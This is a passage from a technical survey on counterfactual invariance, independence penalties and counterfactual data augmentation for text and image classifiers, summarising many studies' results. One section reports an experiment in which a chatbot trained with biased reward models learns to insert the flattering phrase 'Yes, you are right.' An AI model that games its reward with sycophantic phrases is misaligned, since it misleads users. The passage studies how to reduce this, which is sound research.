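Suppose Z is assigned at random and the model predicts 0 for half of the examples at each value of Z. The predictions are then independent of Z, but the shares of the four types could still be λ, λ, ½ − λ and ½ − λ for any λ from 0 to ½ (this λ is not the strength of a penalty). The table shows three possibilities.

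| | λ = 0 | λ = ¼ | λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Always 1 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Equal to Z | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Opposite of Z | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Predicted 1 when Z = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted 1 when Z = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Unchanged when Z changes | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Only the first two types keep their prediction when Z changes, so the share of examples with an unchanged prediction is 2λ, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The first column is the exclusive-or example from earlier. Observational data contains only one prediction for each example, so we can't use it to distinguish the columns.

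Measuring more variables doesn't solve the problem. Fawkes and Evans extend the example with variables that are independent of everything else. Every independence a tester could require then holds, but the share of predictions that stay unchanged can still take any value. They conclude that no set of independences bounds how often predictions would change.

In the table, exact invariance requires λ = ½. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that almost none of the discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences are invariant. This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because even a model with a flip rate of 0.1% counts as a failure, and training doesn't pick a model at random from those that satisfy the independences.

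Accuracy can narrow the range of possible flip rates. Suppose the anti-causal graph is correct and a film-review model is 95% accurate for every combination of rating and genre. Changing the genre doesn't change the correct rating, so a prediction can flip only if the model is wrong before or after the change. The flip rate is therefore at most 10%, a bound that follows from the accuracy within each group rather than from the independence.

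Fawkes and Evans give a short proof of the earlier result that, in almost all discrete causal models, an invariant function can't use any variable that Z affects. Suppose a predictor uses word count, which genre affects. At least two word counts must then give different predictions, so the prediction changes in a causal model where changing the genre switches between them. Invariance corresponds to a polynomial equation in the causal model's probabilities, and a polynomial that is non-zero somewhere is non-zero almost everywhere. Invariance therefore fails in almost all causal models. However, a predictor can satisfy an independence penalty by balancing one affected feature against another.

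Observational data can establish the weaker, distributional kind of invariance. Suppose the rating Y accounts for all the non-causal association between genre and the predictions. If the predictions are also independent of genre given Y, reviews with the same rating would get the same distribution of predictions in any genre. The earlier model that combines genre with whether the word count is even or odd could pass this check, even though changing any review's genre changes its prediction.

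### Is the gap likely in practice?

Fairness researchers have disagreed about the same question. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) disagrees and gives a counterexample.

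In a made-up example, test scores are normally distributed, with an average of 50 in one group and 60 in another and a standard deviation of 10 in both. The predictor measures how many standard deviations a person is above their group's average. Predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Someone in the first group with a score of 60 gets a prediction of 1. If they had belonged to the second group, they might have scored 70 and received the same prediction, or scored 60 and received a prediction of 0. Whether the prediction would have changed depends on how a person's two potential scores are related. Nobody can observe both scores, and Silva points out that even an experiment couldn't settle the question.

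Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly. Under this assumption, counterfactual fairness and the matching group definition are equivalent in the settings they study. Exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence in a model that wasn't trained to be independent of Z. The assumption is harder to defend after training with a penalty on dependence, because cancelling the effects of Z lowers the penalty as much as ignoring Z does. Silva likewise describes building a predictor to satisfy demographic parity as similar to creating an unfaithful distribution.

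### When an invariant model fails the check

An invariant model can also fail the independence check if the causal graph is wrong. Veitch and colleagues assume that X₀ has no other connection to Z, such as a common cause, and they call this their main limitation.

Photographs of faces can violate that assumption. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, edited faces to change visible sex characteristics, such as facial hair and the jawline. These characteristics correlate with hair length but don't cause it, so a classifier could use hair length, give the same answer before and after every edit, and still treat the two groups differently on average.

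The researchers started with 720 edited pairs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and 632 from LFW, another face dataset. Five annotators judged each pair, and 230 CelebA pairs and 144 LFW pairs passed. The task was to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. The table compares ordinary training with a method that penalises different predictions for the two members of a pair. The equalized-odds gap is the largest difference between the sexes in how often the model makes a given prediction for people with the same true label.

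| Dataset and training | Flip rate | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
| CelebA, with pairs | 2.5% | 51.0 points |
| LFW, ordinary | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| LFW, with pairs | 9.2% | 8.7 points |

Training with counterfactual pairs greatly reduced the flip rate, but the equalized-odds gap grew slightly. The same editor and prompts produced the training and test pairs, so the flip rate may have fallen partly because the model learned to ignore the editor's artifacts. Even so, a tester who relied on equalized odds would have missed the improvement.

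A failed check is strong evidence against invariance only if the causal assumptions hold. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in a model of sex, department and university admission without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Unequal admission rates would then rule out counterfactual fairness. But demographic parity is vulnerable to Simpson's paradox, in which a gap between two groups can vanish or reverse within each department. An auditor still has to decide whether sex can legitimately affect admission through the choice of department.

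### Newer penalties and toolkits

MMD compares groups, so it is awkward to use with continuous features such as age or brightness. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduced CIRCE, a penalty that also handles continuous features. Under certain conditions, CIRCE is zero only if conditional independence holds.

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) instead uses distance correlation, which roughly measures whether examples with very different predictions also tend to have very different values of Z. The conditional version makes the same comparison among examples with similar labels. Calculating it directly needs memory proportional to the cube of the batch size, or about a billion numbers for 1,024 examples. *DISCO*'s faster version gives the same result with memory proportional to the square, or about a million numbers.

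Kavak and colleagues prove that under their causal assumptions, independence given Y guarantees what they call causal stability. This doesn't contradict Fawkes and Evans, because causal stability concerns distributions of predictions, not individual predictions.

They also tested the method on generated images of simple shapes, for which they could produce exact counterfactuals. The model had to tell large shapes from small ones, and a shape's horizontal and vertical positions were spurious features. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to both positions. Penalising dependence on both almost removed this sensitivity. Penalising dependence on only the horizontal position reduced sensitivity to both but left some remaining, so a penalty can't be relied on to remove a model's dependence on a spurious feature that nobody has recorded.

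*Beyond Reward Hacking* applies MMD to reward models. For a feature with many values, such as response length, it sorts responses into bins and adds up the MMD between every pair of bins. One experiment uses 60 demographic bins, which gives 1,770 pairs.

In another experiment, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the rest. They trained Llama 3 8B with different reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. This fell to 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with a conditional penalty, which treated preferred and rejected responses separately.

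The causal graph in that paper implies the marginal condition, yet the conditional penalty worked better here. The marginal penalty did better on a test of demographic discrimination, averaging 0.058 compared with 0.084 (lower is better). These results measure the chatbot after further training, so they don't show which penalty makes the reward model itself more invariant. A direct test would add or remove the phrase in an otherwise unchanged answer and compare the two rewards.

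*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates a response's representation into causal and non-causal parts. Its reward model's average reward was nearly constant across response lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03. But these are averages over different responses, and lengthening a particular response could still change its reward. In rewriting experiments, Reber and colleagues found that comparing different responses can give a very different estimate of length bias than comparing each response with an edited version of itself.

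Penalties don't always help on real text. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, released software with 19 training methods for data from several sources, such as hospitals. They trained classifiers on data in which positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other, then tested them on data with the imbalance reversed. The table shows each method's accuracy on its worst combination of label and source, averaged over three datasets.

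| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57% |
| MMD | 58% |
| CDANN, an adversarial method that accounts for the label | 56% |
| Repeating examples from rare combinations | 64% |
| Discarding examples from common combinations | 65% |

In its original form, this MMD method compares sources without regard to the label, so it may be the wrong penalty for the data. That wouldn't explain why CDANN did no better. The last two methods balance the training data so that the source no longer predicts the label. This removes the incentive to use the source and the conflict between the marginal and conditional conditions. Balancing is harder when Z has many rare values, because some combinations of Z and the label have very few examples.

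### Adding generated pairs

Unlike observational data, generated pairs give a tester both predictions for the same example. The tester can then see whether the prediction changes, and so distinguish the columns in Fawkes and Evans's table.

The result depends on the quality of the edits. Jung and colleagues had new annotators check the CelebA pairs. The edit had changed the person's apparent sex in 96.5% of them and had preserved each of three other attributes, including blond hair, in 96.0% on average. The best flip rate on these pairs was 2.5%, so faulty edits could explain all the remaining flips. Faulty edits could also hide some real sensitivity, since an edit that fails to change the feature can't show whether the model uses it.

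Tests on real data can also help decide which edits to generate. *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for examples where a feature is present but the label it usually predicts is wrong. For an NLI model, these might be hypotheses that contain "no" but don't contradict the premise. If the model answers "contradiction" significantly more often for these than for examples without the word, *UNMASK* then runs a counterfactual test on the feature. Screening features this way saves work, but it can discard those whose effects cancel on average, which only a counterfactual test can find.

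## Does invariance or counterfactual training help on new data?

A model that ignores a film's genre loses information that helps predict ratings on the training data, but it may do better on new data where genre and rating are related differently. Veitch and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind only for certain changes in the data.

### Which changes the guarantee covers

Veitch and colleagues call two distributions causally compatible if the same causal graph describes both, each label is equally common in both, and they differ only in the unobserved common causes of Y and Z or in how examples were selected. For example, books might be rare in the training data and common in use, or the training data might include only films with many reviews while the model has to rate every film. The label proportions must match because a change in the share of positive reviews would affect a model's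 accuracy even without any spurious feature.

Under the conditions below, the counterfactually invariant model with the lowest average loss on the training distribution also has the lowest loss of any such model on every causally compatible distribution. This holds when the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. A developer can therefore choose this model without any data from the new setting.

| Structure of the data | Further conditions |
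|---|---|
| Anti-causal | None |
| Causal, with selection but no confounding | The association between Y and Z is purely spurious |
| Causal, with confounding but no selection | The association is purely spurious, and the effects of the text and the confounder on Y add up |

The proof is short for anti-causal data. An invariant model can use only X₀, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, so its best prediction is

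P(Y | X₀) = P(X₀ | Y) P(Y) / P(X₀).

Complaints about a film's sound quality depend on the rating but not on the genre, so P(X₀ | Y) stays the same when the mix of genres changes. P(Y) stays the same by definition, and together they determine P(X₀). Suppose half of all reviews are negative, and sound complaints appear in 20% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. A review with such a complaint has an 80% chance of being negative, however many of the negative reviews are about horror films.

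Additivity matters when there is confounding. Suppose book buyers give many extra "helpful" votes to a review with useful facts, while clothes buyers give only a few. The number of votes a useful fact adds then depends on the mix of customers, so the best model for one shop may not be the best for another. Under additivity, book buyers can give more votes overall, but a useful fact must add the same number of votes in both groups.

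Many real changes fall outside the definition. For example, people express their opinions differently in tweets than in film reviews, so the theorem doesn't apply to a model trained on film reviews and used on tweets.

### Best among invariant models

The theorem compares invariant models only with each other. A model that isn't invariant may do better everywhere, because an invariant model also discards useful features that Z affects.

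Veitch and colleagues show this with an example in which the text contains a signal only when Y and Z are both 1. Suppose reviewers write "hilarious" in every review of a good comedy and nowhere else, and the rest of the text is uninformative. An invariant model has to ignore the word, because it would disappear if the film belonged to another genre. If half of all reviews are positive, the invariant model can't beat 50% accuracy. A model that answers "positive" when it sees "hilarious" and "negative" otherwise scores 80% if good comedies make up 30% of the data and 60% if they make up 10%, and using the word never lowers its accuracy below 50%.

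The best invariant model has the best worst-case performance if the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with at least two labels. In that case, a model that gains from using genre when the correlation runs one way will do worse when the correlation is reversed. But if the new data resembles the training data, a model that uses genre will usually do better.

### Shifts in Amazon reviews and MultiNLI

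Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on the two Amazon tasks from their stress tests, predicting whether readers found a review helpful and whether a product had a "Clothing" tag. The models were supposed to ignore sentiment. In the training data, the label matched the sentiment in 30% of reviews. A match means "helpful" or "Clothing" for a positive review and the opposite for a negative one. The researchers then built test sets with other match rates. A model that used only sentiment could score 70% on data like the training set by always predicting a mismatch, but it would score only 20% if 80% of reviews matched.

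BERT models trained without a penalty lost accuracy quickly as the match rate rose. On the helpfulness task, they did worse than chance at a match rate of 80%. Models trained with the penalty that matched the causal structure did better on the shifted data and somewhat worse on data like the training set, as the theory predicts.

This is a favourable test of the theory because the researchers created the shift themselves. They resampled the reviews for one task, and for the other they set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. They also kept the labels balanced. The results show that approximate invariance helps with this kind of shift, but not how often such shifts occur in practice.

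The MultiNLI experiment used a correlation already in the data, between negation words in the hypothesis and the label "contradiction". The researchers divided the examples into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word, and measured accuracy on the worst group. The conditional penalty, which is the right one for anti-causal data, greatly raised worst-group accuracy and only slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every example, so its worst-group accuracy was 0%.

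If new data contains the same six groups in different proportions, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the six group accuracies, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is less informative about new data where the examples within each group also change.

### Training on Polyjuice's edits

Developers can also add counterfactual examples to the training data. The theorem doesn't cover most experiments of this kind, because they use edits that change the label and aren't designed to make the model invariant to one particular feature. Whether the edits help therefore has to be tested.

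Wu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on original examples plus a smaller number of Polyjuice edits that crowd workers had labelled. For comparison, they trained other models on the same total number of examples, all originals. The table shows some of the results.

| Test data | Originals only | With Polyjuice edits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: same dataset | 92.9% | 92.7% |
| Sentiment: Yelp reviews | 90.0% | 90.1% |
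| Sentiment: tweets (Senti140) | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| Sentiment: film reviews revised by people | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| NLI: same dataset (SNLI) | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| NLI: MultiNLI, matched genres | 86.1% | 86.0% |
| NLI: DNC challenge set | 54.5% | 57.7% |
| NLI: stress tests | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Duplicate questions: same dataset | 84.5% | 84.7% |
| Duplicate questions: PAWS, a challenge set | 37.0% | 38.7% |

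Accuracy on the original datasets hardly changed. The gains came mainly on contrast sets, challenge sets and text unlike the training data, such as tweets. The 3.2-point gain on the revised film reviews may be somewhat inflated because Polyjuice was trained on those revisions.

In a pilot study on NLI and duplicate-question detection, random edits seemed no more useful than the same number of extra original examples, so Wu and colleagues directed Polyjuice to patterns they considered important, such as prepositions. Edits made up only about 7% of the training data in the NLI experiment, and Wu and colleagues found that using as many edits as originals could remove the benefit.

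### Tailor's gain and its cost

Ross and colleagues used Tailor to address NLI models' tendency to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share most of their words. They swapped the agent and patient in SNLI hypotheses, then used each original hypothesis as a premise and its swapped version as the new hypothesis. This produced 10,987 new examples, about 2% the size of SNLI's training set. They trained 20 RoBERTa models on each version of the data and tested them on HANS, a challenge set where every hypothesis reuses words from the premise.

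| Training data | SNLI | HANS overall | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% | 30.5% |
| SNLI and an earlier method's swaps | 91.0% | 67.5% | 95.8% | 39.2% |
| SNLI and Tailor's swaps | 91.1% | 70.5% | 81.3% | 59.7% |

The overall gain of 5.8 points combines a 29.2-point gain on non-entailment with a 17.7-point loss on entailment. The model now answers "entailment" on about 61% of HANS, down from 84%, but the correct share is 50%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general shift away from that answer rather than from identifying who did what more accurately.

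Answering "entailment" less often at random wouldn't explain all of the gain on non-entailment examples. If the original model had changed a random 18% of its "entailment" answers, its accuracy would have fallen to about 81% on the entailment examples but risen only to about 43% on the others. However, requiring more confidence before answering "entailment" could work better. To check this, one could raise the original model's confidence threshold until it also scores 81.3% on entailment, then compare the two models on non-entailment.

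### When human edits did not help

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on three datasets: 1,700 original SNLI examples, the same examples plus the revisions that Kaushik and colleagues had collected from crowd workers (8,300 examples in total), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples.

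On MultiNLI, the models trained with revisions beat those trained on only the 1,700 originals, but were no better than those trained on an equally large set of 8,300 ordinary examples. If a revision takes a worker as long as a new example, Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to collect revisions for training.

One likely reason is that a minimal edit repeats most of the original's words. As a result, the augmented dataset had only 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary dataset of the same size.

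The models trained with revisions did worse than both of the others on the stress test that adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. Huang and colleagues suspected that the revisions had strengthened the association between negation and contradiction.

These results are compatible with the Polyjuice experiment. Edits made up about 80% of Huang and colleagues' augmented dataset, but only 7% of the one Wu and colleagues used for NLI. In the Polyjuice experiment, a similarly small share of human revisions also produced gains on some challenge sets. A few edits may add something new to a large dataset, but one made mostly of edits lacks variety.

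### How incomplete edits can hurt

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how accurate edits can make a model worse. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis says that two children are eating something. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", so the label changes from entailment to contradiction. The word "two" appears in both versions, so it seems irrelevant to the label. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to compare only the verbs, and then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three".

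They formalise this with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1, and each feature has an average of μ for one label and −μ for the other. Robust features keep this relationship in new data, while spurious features lose it. An ideal edit reverses the label and all the robust features but leaves the spurious ones unchanged. Across the originals and edits, the spurious features are then uncorrelated with the label, so the model gives them a weight of zero. But if the edits change only some of the robust features, the others also become uncorrelated with the label, and the model gives them a weight of zero too.

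Whether augmentation still helps depends on how much of the robust signal the edits cover. Suppose the features have unit variance, and the squared averages add up to 1 for the robust features and 1 for the spurious ones. Let s be the edited features' share of the robust total. The error is the mean squared difference from the ideal model's predictions on new data:

- without augmentation: 1/6
- with augmentation: (1 − s) / (2(1 + s)).

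Augmentation therefore hurts when s is below 0.5. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, but solving the regressions from their stated definitions gives 0.5. With either threshold, augmenting with edits that cover too little of the robust signal is worse than not augmenting at all.

To test this on real data, they sorted the crowd workers' NLI revisions by type, using categories based on Polyjuice's codes. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples.

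| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

The columns show accuracy on each type of test edit. Training on inserted words raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it on negation by 14. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, did less harm. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, where training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of test edit. Training on narrow edits therefore doesn't always lower accuracy on other types.

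Accuracy on MultiNLI also rose as the researchers included more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. But collecting more edits in the same way didn't add enough variety. The revisions beat ordinary SNLI data up to about 2,000 examples, after which the ordinary data was better.

The benefit also depended on the model. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with revisions and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with revisions and 73.8% without them. A stronger model may already learn from ordinary examples what a weaker one would learn from revisions.

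### How edits can strengthen a spurious feature

Joshi and He also confirmed Huang and colleagues' suspicion about negation. Hypotheses with a negation word were more often labelled "contradiction" in the augmented data than in the originals. Workers who have to turn an entailment into a contradiction can simply insert "not", like the workers who wrote SNLI's original hypotheses. On MultiNLI examples whose hypothesis contains a negation word but doesn't contradict the premise, accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary training data and 55.7% with revisions. On the negation stress test, it fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

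Word overlap was a similar problem. When nearly all the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise, the label was "entailment" even more often in the augmented data than in the original data.

Editing only the premise, as Román Jaimes does, avoids the negation problem because it can't add negation words to the hypothesis. The edits could still leave patterns in the premises.

To train reward models, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to improve or worsen one relevant quality of an answer, such as its accuracy. The rewrite may also change irrelevant qualities such as length, so the method adds pairs of answers labelled as ties. It makes these pairs by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers that question, so any difference in quality between them no longer matters. Training then penalises the reward model if it still prefers the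 longer answer.

### Results with newer generators

Studies from 2022 had suggested that better generation methods could overcome some of these problems. *AutoCAD* uses a classifier to find the words that most affect the classifier's prediction, then a T5 model to replace them to fit a new label. It reports consistent gains on out-of-domain and challenge data, while ordinary augmentation, such as replacing words with synonyms, usually lowered accuracy on NLI. However, the same classifier filters the edits, so it may discard those that would correct its reliance on a spurious feature.

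*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that looser, more varied rewrites worked better than minimal edits for sentiment on out-of-domain data, though the rewrites still had to be fairly similar to the originals. *CoBA* (2025) also moves away from minimal edits and tries to counter several biases at once. This fits Joshi and He's explanation, since a looser rewrite changes more of the robust features. However, looser rewrites would also make a stress test harder to interpret.

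More recent results suggest that the quality of the edits matters a great deal. *Macro* (2026) fine-tuned a model for multilingual text classification with counterfactuals from several generators. Only its own generator improved accuracy on both datasets, and a weaker one lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. The tests used ordinary data from the same datasets, where fine-tuning without edits had already achieved most of the possible gain.

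*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) illustrates with beer reviews how some errors in generated edits do more harm than others. Suppose beers that smell good usually taste good, and we want a model to judge smell without using comments about taste. If the generator makes both the smell and the taste negative, the edited review is fluent, but taste still predicts the label. If it instead replaces the comment about taste with a second comment about smell, the review makes little sense, but taste no longer predicts the label. The first error therefore does more harm, but a fluency filter would keep that edit because it reads well.

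The clearest gains come when training data is scarce. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) trained small student models to imitate larger teacher models using between 8 and 512 examples. Half of the examples were edits that changed the teacher's prediction. Students trained on 8 IMDb examples mixed this way scored more than 10 points higher than students trained on 8 original examples.

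They reason that an example near the teacher's decision boundary gives more information about where the boundary lies. In logistic regression, an example's information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. However, the student learns to copy the teacher's boundary, so if the teacher uses a spurious feature, the student may too.

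*CoffeQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026), a study of question answering, found smaller gains on new kinds of data. Kehelella and Dutta had GPT-4o-mini edit a passage so that it supported a different answer to the same question, then trained student models on 16 to 256 examples. The table gives average F1 scores, which measure how many words the student's answer shares with the correct one.

| Test | T5, originals only | T5, with edits | Qwen2.5, originals only | Qwen2.5, with edits |
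|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| Other datasets | 53.4 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Passages with the answer replaced | 66.7 | 69.6 | 49.2 | 53.6 |

With 16 examples, Qwen2.5 scored slightly lower on other datasets when half of the examples were edits (58.1 instead of 58.9). The comparison may also favour the edits. Both methods used the originals about which the teacher was least certain, and Kehelella and Dutta had found that such examples make poor training data. The students trained with edits were given only half as many of these originals. Using randomly chosen originals for comparison would show how much of the gain comes from the edits.

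Vision-language models show a trade-off similar to Tailor's. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned such models on generated images in which a spurious feature was misleading, then tested them on spurious correlations that the training images didn't cover. Accuracy on these rose substantially, so the models had learned something more general than a list of features to ignore. But accuracy fell on images without a spurious correlation. Training on both kinds of image reduced this loss but also made the gains somewhat smaller.

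### Passing tests from the same generator

Many of these studies report their largest gains on test examples that resemble the training edits. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) trained models to judge opinions about one aspect of a product or service, such as the food at a restaurant. Adding its edits to the training data raised accuracy on ordinary test examples from 87.2% to 88.4% and the score on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. In Kehelella and Dutta's study, the training edits changed the answer in a passage. Qwen2.5 gained 4.3 points on test passages with a replaced answer, but only 0.7 points on other datasets.

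Such a gap doesn't prove that the model has only learned the generator's patterns, because a model that relies on spurious features can also improve most on counterfactual pairs. But there are at least two ways for a model to pass a counterfactual test while still using the spurious feature.

Counterfactual training can fail on new data when the generator covers only part of the feature. Suppose a sentiment model relies on actors' names, and a developer trains it on reviews with the names swapped. If the generator always draws from the same 50 actors, the model can learn to ignore only those 50. Its flip rate on new edits from the same generator could be near 0%, while other names still affect its predictions as much as before. Joshi and He's results show the same problem with types of edit. The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on negation.

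The edits may also contain a clue to the label. Suppose a language model adds "unfortunately" nearly every time it makes a positive review negative. A classifier trained on these edits can learn that "unfortunately" means "negative" and still classify every review without the word by genre. On test pairs from the same generator, it may use the word to label the edited reviews correctly, which would raise its consistency.

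Splitting the edits into training and test sets doesn't solve either problem, because both sets have the same gaps and clues. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) split Polyjuice's edits this way in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*. People labelled only 10% of the training edits, and a second classifier labelled the rest by comparing each edit with its original. Robustness on the held-out edits improved by 18–20%. Errors on six out-of-domain datasets also fell by 14–21%, so the models must have learned more than patterns specific to Polyjuice's edits. But those datasets weren't designed to reverse a particular correlation, so the improvement doesn't show which features the models stopped using.

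A stronger test would use edits from a different generator or from people, and include values of the feature that the training edits left out. Real examples that reverse the usual correlation, such as hypotheses that contain "not" but don't contradict the premise, are also useful because they contain no traces of a generator.
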